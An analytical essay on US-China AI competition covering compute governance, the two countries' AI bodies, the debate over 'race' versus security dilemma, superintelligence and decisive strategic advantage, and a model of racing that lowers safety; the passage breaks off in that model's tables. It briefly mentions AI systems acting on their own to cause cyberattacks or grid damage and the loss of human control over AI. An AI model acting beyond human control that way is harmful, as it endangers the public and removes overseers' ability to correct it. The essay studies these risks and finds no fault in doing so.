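# The US-China AI race: arguments for managing it, and the role of compute governance

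## The two countries, their AI developers and the computing power they need

The United States and China are home to most of the companies that build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and both governments count on the technology for economic and military strength. American officials usually describe their competition as a race. In a November 2025 order, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*, President Donald Trump declared that America was "in a race for global technology dominance" in AI. Chinese leaders want their country to lead the world in AI by 2030, according to *China's Evolving Industrial Policy for AI* (2025), an analysis by the American research institute RAND.

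Both governments also face the risk that an AI system acting on its own could set off a cyberattack or damage a power grid without anyone in Washington or Beijing intending it. VOA, a broadcaster funded by the US government, reported that they agreed in September 2026 to keep talking about AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of dangerous incidents. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that their presidents agreed on "minimum guardrails" in November. Many writers on AI policy want the two countries to go further. They argue that the countries should manage their rivalry, keeping it within limits that protect both, and stop treating it as a military contest that one of them has to win.

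### What a frontier model is, and what it takes to build and run one

These AI systems are general-purpose, meaning that one model can draft a contract, write software, describe a photograph and answer questions in physics. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time, so last year's frontier model may no longer be one today.

Nearly all of these models are artificial neural networks, which are mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers, or weights. To train one, a developer feeds it huge quantities of text, images and other data and gradually adjusts the weights to improve its predictions, such as its guess at the next word of a sentence. The finished model is essentially a file of numbers. Developers then refine it, for example by having people grade its answers and adjusting the weights toward the answers that scored well. This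 refinement used to need much less computing than the initial training (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*), but it has since become more important. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which draws on more than a hundred experts, finds that improvements increasingly come from work done after the initial training.

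Deployment is the stage at which people use the trained model. Each time someone asks it a question, a computer runs the question through all those weights, a step engineers call inference. One answer takes very little computing compared with a training run, but a popular service gives an enormous number of answers. Sastry and colleagues judged that running models already took up most of the world's AI computing, and they cite an estimate by Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90% of its own workload. Newer models need even more computing because they write out long chains of intermediate steps before they reply. Bengio and colleagues credit this technique with particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science.

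All this work consists of a vast number of simple arithmetic operations, many of which a machine can do in parallel. Graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that engineers first developed to draw images on a screen, are good at this, and researchers began to train neural networks on them between about 2010 and 2012. Today's AI chips are high-end processors for the same kind of work. Companies install them by the thousand in data centers, which link the chips together and supply them with large amounts of electricity.

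The usual measure of training is the number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered American companies to notify the government of any model whose training would take more than 10²⁶ operations, a 1 with 26 zeros after it. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but the figure is still a useful reference point. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to reach 10²⁶ at full speed. A hundred thousand such chips would need eleven and a half days, and somewhat longer in practice, since chips rarely run at full speed. In early 2024 no publicly known model had used that much compute in training. But according to Sastry and colleagues, the training compute of notable models had been doubling about every six months since the start of the 2010s,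 a rate that amounts to a thousandfold increase in five years.

When a country is short of chips, its developers can train fewer and smaller models and serve fewer users with the models they have. RAND found that Chinese companies faced this shortage in 2025 and were rationing their computing power between training and deployment.

### Why governments reach for the chips

"Compute" is the field's shorthand for computing power, one of three technical ingredients of an AI model. The others are data and algorithms, the procedures that turn data into a working model. Data, algorithms and finished models can all be sent abroad by email, but chips have to be physically shipped. Sastry and colleagues base their case for compute governance on this difference. Large data centers are hard to hide, sellers can refuse to supply a buyer, chips can be counted and their speed rated, and a handful of companies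 dominate the key steps in making them.

Compute governance means steering AI development by controlling, tracking or checking the chips and data centers it needs. A government can use it to deny computing power to a rival, and two governments could use it to check each other's compliance with an agreement.

Export controls are an example of the first use. They require a seller to get a government license before shipping listed goods to certain countries or companies. Since October 2022, the United States has used them to keep China from getting the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them.

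Compute is an imperfect measure of how dangerous a model is. Biden's order set a threshold a thousand times lower than its general one, at 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. Sastry and colleagues concede that some narrow models could be dangerous even though they use too little compute to detect by counting chips. The case for monitoring compute is strongest for frontier models, which are also the ones the two countries compete over.

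### The developers

The main American developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, through its laboratory Google DeepMind; Meta; and Elon Musk's xAI. Outside China, Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the market for rented computing power, and in 2024 most large developers belonged to or partnered with one of the three. Nvidia, also American, designs the chips that developers in both countries most want.

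RAND's list of Chinese AI developers includes the start-ups DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, and the much larger technology companies Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), Baidu (ERNIE) and Tencent (Hunyuan). ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, also invests heavily in AI. Huawei makes the Ascend series, a leading Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips. In mid-2025 RAND judged that Ascend chips trailed Nvidia's in performance and production volume, and it counted fewer than ten models trained on Huawei hardware.

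Chinese institutions produced 35 notable AI models in 2025 and American institutions produced 59, according to a Stanford University count cited in Mint's *China is moving fast on AI. It's also keeping it in line*. Estimates of the gap between the two countries' best models range from a few months to two years.

### The officials

The White House sets the direction in Washington, and so far it has mostly left the companies to themselves. In June 2026 Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), that credits America's lead partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The order also created a voluntary scheme for the most capable models. According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the National Security Agency (NSA, the electronic intelligence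 service), the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and the Treasury develop a secret benchmark, which the NSA then uses to decide which new models count as frontier models. Biden's order had drawn that line with a published number.

According to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026), Congress has passed no law that broadly regulates AI, though California and some other states have enacted their own rules. In October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". Its other members are the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office, and the Pentagon's under secretary for research. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff and has 120 days to assess AI's risks and opportunities. Its job is to coordinate federal agencies, and according to Eastern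 Eye's *Trump's AI power move*, the White House is not presenting it as a regulator. The Commerce Department administers the export controls. By mid-2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the chief American negotiator on trade with China, also appeared to be leading the AI talks.

More bodies shape AI policy in China than in the United States, and outsiders see less of how they work. Matt Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* explains that ministries and agencies write nearly all the rules, but the Communist Party holds the real power over them through its commissions and its committees inside the ministries.

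| Body | Its part in AI policy, on Sheehan's account |
|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Writes and enforces most binding AI rules; runs the registration and testing of models before release |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Plans the economy; coordinates AI policy across ministries; leads the "AI Plus" plan to spread AI through the economy |
| Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) | Advises the leadership on where the science is heading; funds major projects |
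| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Handles industrial uses of AI and much of the technical work behind standards and tests |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs (MFA) | Conducts AI diplomacy, with its arms control department as coordinator |

Sheehan says some of this is informed guesswork. Beijing never announced the NDRC's coordinating role, and he can't tell how well the coordination works. He is more confident about the CAC. For most of the past five years it tested models mainly for political content. It turned to dangers such as AI-enabled cyberattacks only in the last two years or so, and one of its standards bodies has taken up the loss of human control over AI. He also thinks negotiation is harder because Chinese officials often have either power or experience of dealing with Americans, but not both.

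### "Super intelligence" in American documents

Researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that far exceeds people in nearly every field. The American government now uses almost the same word for AI in general. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy papers. His stated reason is that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The order, printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, does not change older documents.

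For now, the new term means the same as the old one. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes its definition, which refers to the existing one in American law, a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals that people have set. A program that suggests films fits that description. Trump has asked his science adviser to propose a new definition for Congress, so the meaning may change.

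China has not adopted the term "Super Intelligence". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording" but kept using "artificial intelligence" in the same statement. The White House's "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with Beijing therefore refers to talks about AI in general, and the name does not imply an agreement about machines more intelligent than humans.

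### Companies against companies, states against states

People who speak of "the AI race" tend to conflate competition between companies in the same country with competition between the United States and China. A company can lose to a domestic rival while its country wins. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for customers, investors and engineers, and all three work in the United States under the same laws. In China, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba compete in much the same way. The American and Chinese governments have other goals, such as economic growth, military capability and protection from each other's attacks.

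How far the Chinese state directs its AI companies matters because Americans who picture a single national project in China will expect it to exploit any US pause at once. For *China's AI Landscape*, Zilan Qian examined more than 6,000 records from the registry where developers must file any public-facing AI model before launch. She found that private companies drive development, leading developers specialize in different kinds of model, and local governments compete to attract the industry. The registry has large gaps, since it excludes companies' internal systems and non-public research, so it can't rule out a hidden state effort. RAND, using a different approach, also attributes most of the industry's growth to private firms. It describes state money, including an $8.2 billion fund for start-ups, as helping a sector that was already strong.

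Competition between AI companies in one country and competition between the United States and China call for different remedies. A government can ease the pressure on domestic companies to hurry by passing a law that binds every developer in the country, but no one has such authority over both the United States and China. This is why American officials who oppose a slowdown talk about China and seldom about Google. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal*, as reported in The Korea Times' *Trump confirms national intelligence chief as new AI czar* (2026). David Sacks, who held the AI post before him, has taken a different line. Last September he told the heads of the AI companies that if they wanted to slow down they should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", implying that the companies can choose their own pace.

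That disagreement rests on whether competition pushes both countries to deploy AI faster than they otherwise would, and whether they can limit it without one of them losing ground. The first could be true and the second false. Each government might prefer a slower pace but keep going because it cannot tell whether the other has slowed down too. Chips matter here because they are among the few parts of AI development that an outsider can hope to count.

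## Race, arms race or managed competition: what each description claims

Scholars of international relations use the term "security dilemma" when two governments both hurry because neither can tell what the other is doing. Politicians usually say "race" or "arms race" instead, and the choice of words affects policy. Slowing down is foolish in a race if the winner takes everything, but in a security dilemma both countries would be safer if each could reassure the other.

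### What would have to be true

In a race, at least two competitors pursue the same goal, there is some way to tell when one of them has reached it, and the reward goes mainly to whoever gets there first. The contest to land people on the Moon fits this description, but competition between carmakers doesn't, because it never ends and the company in second place can do very well.

In an arms race, states that fear each other build up their military means in response to one another. The political scientist Michael Wallace proposed a measurable definition in 1979, which Scharre (2021) applies to AI in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*. Wallace required the military spending of two or more countries to grow abnormally fast at the same time because of their rivalry, not for domestic reasons. The countries also had to have roughly comparable capabilities and closely linked foreign and defense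 policies. Military spending has historically grown by 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, but in an arms race it grows by more than 10 percent, sometimes by 20 or 25. Other scholars set a different threshold or give no number, but they generally look for rapid growth too. The standard examples are the British and German navies before the First World War and the American and Soviet nuclear arsenals.

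The term "security dilemma" covers more cases than "race" or "arms race" because it requires neither a finish line nor a surge in spending. The political scientist Robert Jervis described it in 1978 as the problem that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Charles Glaser later pointed out that this isn't always bad for the state taking the steps, since a less secure rival may be easier to deter. But if the rival responds, both may end up poorer and no safer, or facing a more destructive kind of war than before. The description fits only if each side is acting largely out of fear and has difficulty telling the other's defensive measures from preparations for attack. If either side wants to dominate the other, the description is wrong and reassurance won't help.

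Managed competition is more a policy than a description. Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister, proposed "managed strategic competition" for the whole US-China relationship in his 2022 book *The Avoidable War*. Under his proposal, the two governments would tell each other which limits they must not cross, compete hard within them, and cooperate where their interests coincide. For this to work with AI, both governments must fear some outcomes more than they value the advantage they might gain by risking them, and each must be able to check whether the other is respecting the limits. They wouldn't have to stop building weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of their missile launchers in 1972 but kept improving the missiles.

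### Military spending and military programs

Scharre found that the United States and China met several of Wallace's conditions, since their capabilities were roughly comparable and their defense policies closely linked, but that they did not meet the condition on spending. Bloomberg Government estimated the Pentagon's spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of a budget of more than $700 billion. Private companies spend far more on AI than the Pentagon, but, as Scharre notes, counting that spending would weaken the case for calling it an *arms* race, because most of it doesn't go into weapons.

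Those figures are six years old, and military AI has grown since. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024 (a narrower measure than Bloomberg's), or about 31 percent a year. Wallace's threshold is far lower, but it applies to a country's total military spending. Since $1.8 billion is about a quarter of 1 percent even of the 2020 budget, this growth does not by itself amount to an arms race.

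Still, there is considerable evidence that the military side of the competition is real. By 2018, the Pentagon was using algorithms from its Project Maven against the Islamic State (Defense One, *The Pursuit of AI Is More Than an Arms Race*, 2018). On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply drones and other robotic systems for all the armed services. It would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, 2026). Combatant commands are the top-level organizations that run military operations in a particular region or of a particular type. The United States rarely adds one, and the last was Space Command in 2019 (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*).

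The new command is still only a plan that Congress has to approve, and Hegseth's target date is October 1, 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress*. His stated reasons also fit Wallace's definition poorly. In the remarks quoted in MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*, he talks about the lessons of the war in Ukraine and the need to adapt equipment faster, and he doesn't mention China. On other occasions he has freely used the language of a race. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, quote an order in which he told the military to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't quite do what people want.

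China's armed forces have similar ambitions, though outsiders know less about them. The Conversation's *China and the US are racing to develop AI weapons* reported in 2018 that Beijing was pursuing a range of military uses of AI to exploit weak points in American forces, but had not yet set out a formal strategy for these uses. China's 2019 defense white paper said that "intelligent warfare" was on the horizon. According to Scharre, some Chinese scholars expect a battlefield "singularity", when combat moves too fast for people to make the decisions.

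That prospect shows the security dilemma most clearly. Robert Work, then the deputy defense secretary, asked in 2016 what the United States would do if its competitors handed decisions to machines that decided faster, even if they decided badly. Each military might prefer to keep people in charge but would have a reason to automate once it suspected the other of doing so. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but that understanding doesn't cover a drone fight or a cyberattack. Scharre compares the problem to high-frequency trading, in which competing programs have caused sudden crashes. Regulators can temporarily halt trading on a stock exchange, but no equivalent authority can pause a fight between two hostile militaries. Scharre accepts the phrase "arms race in speed" here, in the loose sense that biologists use for predators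 and prey.

Scharre's case against the term "arms race" holds if the term means what Wallace meant by it, at least on the spending figures above. It doesn't show that military competition in AI is small or safe, and Scharre doesn't claim that it does.

### A technology more like electricity than like a missile

Scharre's other objection is that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internal combustion engine, with uses in nearly every industry, rather than a weapon. *The Algorithms of August* (2018), published by CNAS, the Washington think tank where he works, makes the same comparison but predicts many AI arms races, because civilian and military uses are hard to separate and many countries can develop the algorithms.

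Few people dispute that AI is comparable to earlier general-purpose technologies, which have changed the balance of power more than most weapons have. Scharre gives the industrial revolution as an example. In 1790 China had roughly a third of the world's manufacturing output and Europe about a quarter. By 1900 Europe had 62 percent and China 6 percent, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 percent of the world's land. A country that missed a similar shift with AI could lose more than it would by falling behind in missiles.

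The comparison does change the idea of how a country gets ahead. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that a general-purpose technology strengthens a country as it spreads through the economy, which takes decades and depends on large numbers of ordinary engineers. The country that makes the breakthrough may not gain the most. In the late nineteenth century, on his account, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States rose further because it adopted machine tools across its industries and trained people to use them. On this view, a government comparing countries should look at how widely each uses AI, not only at which has the best model.

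Recent model prices give Ding's argument some support. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that several Chinese models launched around the Lunar New Year came within a few percent of the leading American ones, at about a tenth of the price. When good models are cheap and plentiful, the advantage comes from putting them to use. The Trump administration has adopted part of this reasoning. Transformer reports that David Sacks, when he was the White House's AI adviser, said that winning meant getting the world to run on American technology.

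The history may not carry over, for two reasons. Electric motors spread slowly because factories had to be rebuilt around them and workers had to learn new trades, whereas an AI system that can largely adapt itself to a new task might spread far faster. Some uses also don't have to spread to matter. A single intelligence agency with a model that is very good at breaking into computers could do a great deal of harm while the rest of the economy was still working out how to use AI.

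### Whether there is a finish line, and a prize that lasts

The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan compares the AI race with the space race. Arbel and Tokson, two American law professors, object that the space race ended with the Moon landing, while the AI race has no comparable endpoint. Countries will keep gaining capabilities, and the leader may change from one year to the next. They argue that the only way to win for good would be to use a temporary lead to disable the rival permanently, by conquering it, destroying its ability to do AI research or threatening it with annihilation. They want American officials to say so if this is what they mean by winning.

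Arbel and Tokson also argue that a lead in AI erodes as rivals learn from the leader's work. Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason in steps before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but other developers could see that the approach worked, and four months later DeepSeek released R1, which also reasoned in steps. A developer can also train its model on a better model's answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic says it has found DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax doing this, with more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If Arbel and Tokson are right, faster American progress also speeds up China's.

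Arbel and Tokson themselves raise two counterexamples, stealth aircraft and the lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips. The leaders in both fields have stayed ahead for decades because their advantage rests on factories, capital and know-how that nobody can get from a published paper. They think AI is different. That seems right for algorithms, which can spread between the US and China in four months. It seems only half right for AI as a whole, since developers train and run their models on chips made with those same lithography machines, and a chip industry can't be transferred that quickly.

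The most serious argument that the race has a finish line rests on superintelligence, as researchers use the word. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead that would let its owner achieve "complete world domination" (quoted in *Counter considerations on AI arms races*). The argument is roughly that once AI systems can do AI research, they help build better systems, which do better research, and progress speeds up sharply. A country that was slightly ahead when this began would soon be far ahead. Its AI would find the rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or design a missile defense that works, and the rival could no longer deter an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation.

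Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this kind of case in a widely read 2024 essay. According to Transformer, similar ideas had already persuaded senior people in the Biden administration and shaped its chip policy.

Suppose China stays six months behind the United States. If AI capability doubles once a year, the United States is ahead by a factor of 1.4. If it doubles every month, the factor is 64. So even a lead that never grows in calendar time could become overwhelming if progress becomes fast enough. Arbel and Tokson doubt that it will, because each further gain tends to take a larger increase in computing power than the one before, and because hardware and electricity would limit AIs doing research as they limit human researchers. Many people who research AI are less sure. In a 2023 survey cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum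 and Dung, 2026), more than half of respondents saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

Whether better AI would lead to military domination is also disputed. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Arbel and Tokson add that many of China's nuclear systems aren't connected to networks, so hacking won't disable them. Rendall and colleagues reply that guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas pondering how humans could defeat them. They also object to Fearon's suggestion that nobody can usefully define something nobody can conceive of, pointing out that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine but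 people still died of them. This is a fair reply to anyone who is certain that superintelligence can't be decisive, but it gives no reason to think that superintelligence would be. Nobody has evidence that could settle the question now.

The case for racing gains little even if its supporters' assumptions are right. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts those assumptions, which are that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put their own survival first. A nuclear-armed state that saw its rival approaching such an advantage would then have a strong motive to attack before it was too late, and the more decisive the advantage, the stronger the motive. The race would also make it more likely that people lose control of the AI, and that whoever did control it could do away with liberal democracy.

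Sarah Kreps takes the opposite view in a collection of papers, Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people can, and many researchers expect superintelligence to follow it. Kreps argues that most of the danger comes from the long, uncertain period before AGI arrives, when governments are most likely to miscalculate, so getting through it faster could make the world more stable. Her argument assumes that AGI's arrival would reduce this uncertainty, which there is some reason to doubt. As Rendall and colleagues observe, nobody can count AI capabilities the way inspectors count missiles, and developers' tests are imprecise, so two governments could disagree about whether AGI had arrived.

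### Whether China is racing toward superintelligence

Even if superintelligence would be decisive, the US and China are racing for it only if both are trying to build it. In his paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge denies that China is trying to. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of such a race "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

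The Chinese government's documents mostly support him. The goal of leading the world by 2030 does come from a 2017 government plan, which started the American worry. But the AI Plus initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, according to Transformer. It aims to get AI into industry, raise growth and help the country cope with an aging population. The five-year plan published in March 2026 does mention general AI, in a cautious phrase about exploring paths toward it. That phrase may suggest more in English than in Chinese, where the usual term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". The National Development and Reform Commission, which coordinates AI Plus, has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

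China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, published in July 2025, three days after the American Action Plan, calls for international cooperation on AI safety and for helping poorer countries use the technology. It deserves less weight as evidence of China's aims, because Beijing wrote it for a foreign audience and a government racing in secret would have good reason to publish the same text.

Spending is harder to fake than rhetoric, and American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers. By the time the publication Transformer counted, the Chinese start-up Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, including its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. The Chinese government also hasn't moved to gather the country's computing power in one place, as a serious state project to build AGI would require.

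China's shortage of chips weakens this evidence. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power would make no sense for laboratories with fewer advanced chips and less money, and that spreading AI through industry suits China's strengths. She may well be right, but then it is hard to tell whether China doesn't want to race or lacks the chips and money to do so. Its actions with a plentiful supply of chips would be better evidence of its intentions than any plan it has published so far.

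Some evidence points the other way. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites the Bank of China's announcement of a trillion yuan in investment and a Reuters report that China told its AI leaders to avoid traveling to the United States for security reasons. One would expect such large sums and new secrecy early in a state-run race, but also from a government that regards AI as an important industry and worries about spies.

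Chinese developers also mean quite different things by AGI. Several prominent scientists, among them Zhu Songchun, who heads a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, and the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, believe that true general intelligence needs a body and can't come from language models alone. Depending on whether they are right, either the Americans or part of Chinese research is pursuing the wrong goal. A race in the strict sense requires a shared goal, and in either case it isn't clear that the two countries have one.

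The people arguing that China isn't racing overlap a good deal. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the study behind Transformer's article, and Rendall and colleagues rely on him for their main quotation. But Matt Sheehan, who has mapped China's AI bureaucracy from the outside, also sees AI Plus as the work of a party focused on what a technology can do for its goals over the next five years. Based on what is publicly known, the Chinese state wants to lead in AI but shows no sign of a crash program to build superintelligence. It is unclear whether it has started one in secret, or would start one if it had the chips.

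Private companies could reach superintelligence without any such program. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a passage arguing that the actual race to AGI is between mostly American companies. That race fully meets the definition, because OpenAI and Anthropic openly say they are trying to build AGI and each wants to build it first.

### The missile gap

Americans have raced against an imagined lead before. Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction* recalls that policymakers in Washington came to fear in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was outpacing them. The Soviets had launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, and a rocket that could do that could also carry a warhead to America. US intelligence estimates allowed for hundreds of Soviet intercontinental missiles within a few years. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged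 the fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. But American reconnaissance satellites then found hardly any missiles, and by September 1961 the intelligence agencies put the number of Soviet launchers at between 10 and 25, fewer than the United States had.

There was still an arms race. Both countries were building long-range missiles to use against each other, though Americans were wrong about who was ahead. The security dilemma fits what followed fairly well: the United States built up to 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union, now actually behind, spent the rest of the decade catching up. It doesn't fit perfectly, because Kennedy's administration knew in its first year that the gap was a myth and kept building anyway. It did so partly because of domestic politics and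 an air force that wanted more missiles, and Wallace's definition excludes growth from such domestic causes.

The nearest parallel in AI comes from a *New Yorker* story cited by Transformer. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One of the officials later concluded that it was a sales pitch. In 2019 the presidential candidate Andrew Yang said in a televised debate that America was losing "the AI arms race to China", according to Foreign Policy (2019).

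The comparison is limited because the missile gap was a mistake about numbers, which satellites could correct. Today's dispute is mainly about what China intends, and a photograph of a data center doesn't show what its owners are training or why. Fear of a nonexistent lead could therefore last longer this time, as could false confidence that there is nothing to fear.

### Whether calling it a race makes it one

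Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguish the dangers of an actual race from the dangers of talking about one. They warn that the talk alone might make conflict more likely and encourage developers to cut corners on safety. Arbel and Tokson go further and call the AI race a "hyperstition", a belief that makes itself true through what people do because of it. In their account, America invests more because it thinks it is in a race, China takes the investment as a sign of hostile intent and invests more too, and both sides see each round as proof that they were right. Scharre advises governments to stop claiming that there is an AI arms race, since the claim gives other militaries a reason to skimp on testing.

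His example of the harm skimping can do is the V-22 Osprey, a military aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Pressed for time, its developers carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect, and that effect later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The pressure came from a funding deadline, not from a foreign rival. The case shows that militaries cut corners when they hurry, but it doesn't show that the word "race" makes them hurry.

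There is little direct evidence about the effect of the word "race", but Transformer reports one anecdote. Samm Sacks, an American researcher, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant told the meeting that this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

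But Americans have talked about an AI race with China since about 2017, and in 2024 a commission that advises Congress called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. If such talk easily produced a race, AGI should feature prominently in Chinese strategy by now, yet AI Plus leaves it out. Washington hasn't always acted as though it believed this talk, either. Rendall and colleagues point out that it has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which is odd if it believes it is in a race that will decide who rules the world.

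## A model of how competition lowers safety

Developers who fear losing an AI race may take fewer precautions than they would without competitors. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a short mathematical model of this problem, and many later models of AI races build on it or try to correct it. In the model, several teams, which can be companies or countries, each want to build the first powerful AI and can get there sooner by skimping on safety.

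### Capability, safety and enmity

Each team starts with a capability, a number that stands for its talent, money and equipment. It then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every possible precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. A team with capability 0.9 and safety 0.5 scores 0.4 and loses to a weaker team with capability 0.7 and safety 0.2, which scores 0.5.

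The winner's AI then either works or causes a disaster, and the chance that it works equals the winner's safety level. In this example, the weaker team wins and has an 80 percent chance of causing a disaster. The loser's precautions make no difference, because only the winner's AI runs.

Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 no matter who causes it, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams and ranges from 0 to 1. At enmity 0, a team doesn't care who wins as long as the AI works, while at enmity 1 it dislikes a rival's safe victory as much as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, which would describe rivals who prefer a disaster to losing.

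The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

### How much safety a lead buys

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing, but the laggard's temptation to overtake limits how safe the leader can be.

If the leader chooses safety *s* and the laggard lets it win, the laggard gets a rival's success with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to it. To overtake, the laggard has to make up the lead by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Its AI then works with that probability, so overtaking is worth just under *s* − Δ. The laggard holds back as long as

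*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ,

which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader therefore sets its safety at the lead divided by the enmity, or at 1 if the ratio is larger than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result with only a line of explanation. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, also arrive at it, as a special case of a more general model.

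| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 67% |

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, if the leader chooses safety 0.4, the laggard gets 0.2 by holding back and slightly less by overtaking, so it holds back. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the laggard would get 0.25 by holding back but almost 0.3 by overtaking, so it would overtake and win the race.

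Suppose a government adopts a policy that raises its lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but angers its rival, so that enmity rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The lead grows by half and enmity by four fifths, so the leader's safety falls from 0.4 to 0.33. A bigger lead makes the race safer only if it grows by a larger proportion than enmity does. Nobody has measured enmity between the United States and China on this scale, so the formula can't be used to determine whether a particular policy would make the race safer. It does show that an argument for a policy is incomplete if it leaves out the policy's effect on enmity.

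These leads are measured in abstract units. A lead of 0.2 equals a fifth of what a team gives up by going from no precautions to full precautions. Nobody knows how long full precautions would delay a team, so the leads can't be converted into months.

### The number of teams and what they know

Armstrong and colleagues also work out the average danger before anyone knows how large the lead will be. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and some maximum. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains, a high maximum means that teams probably need to give up only a small part of their score to be safe, so skimping gains them little. The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster:

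| Teams | Enmity | Maximum capability | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
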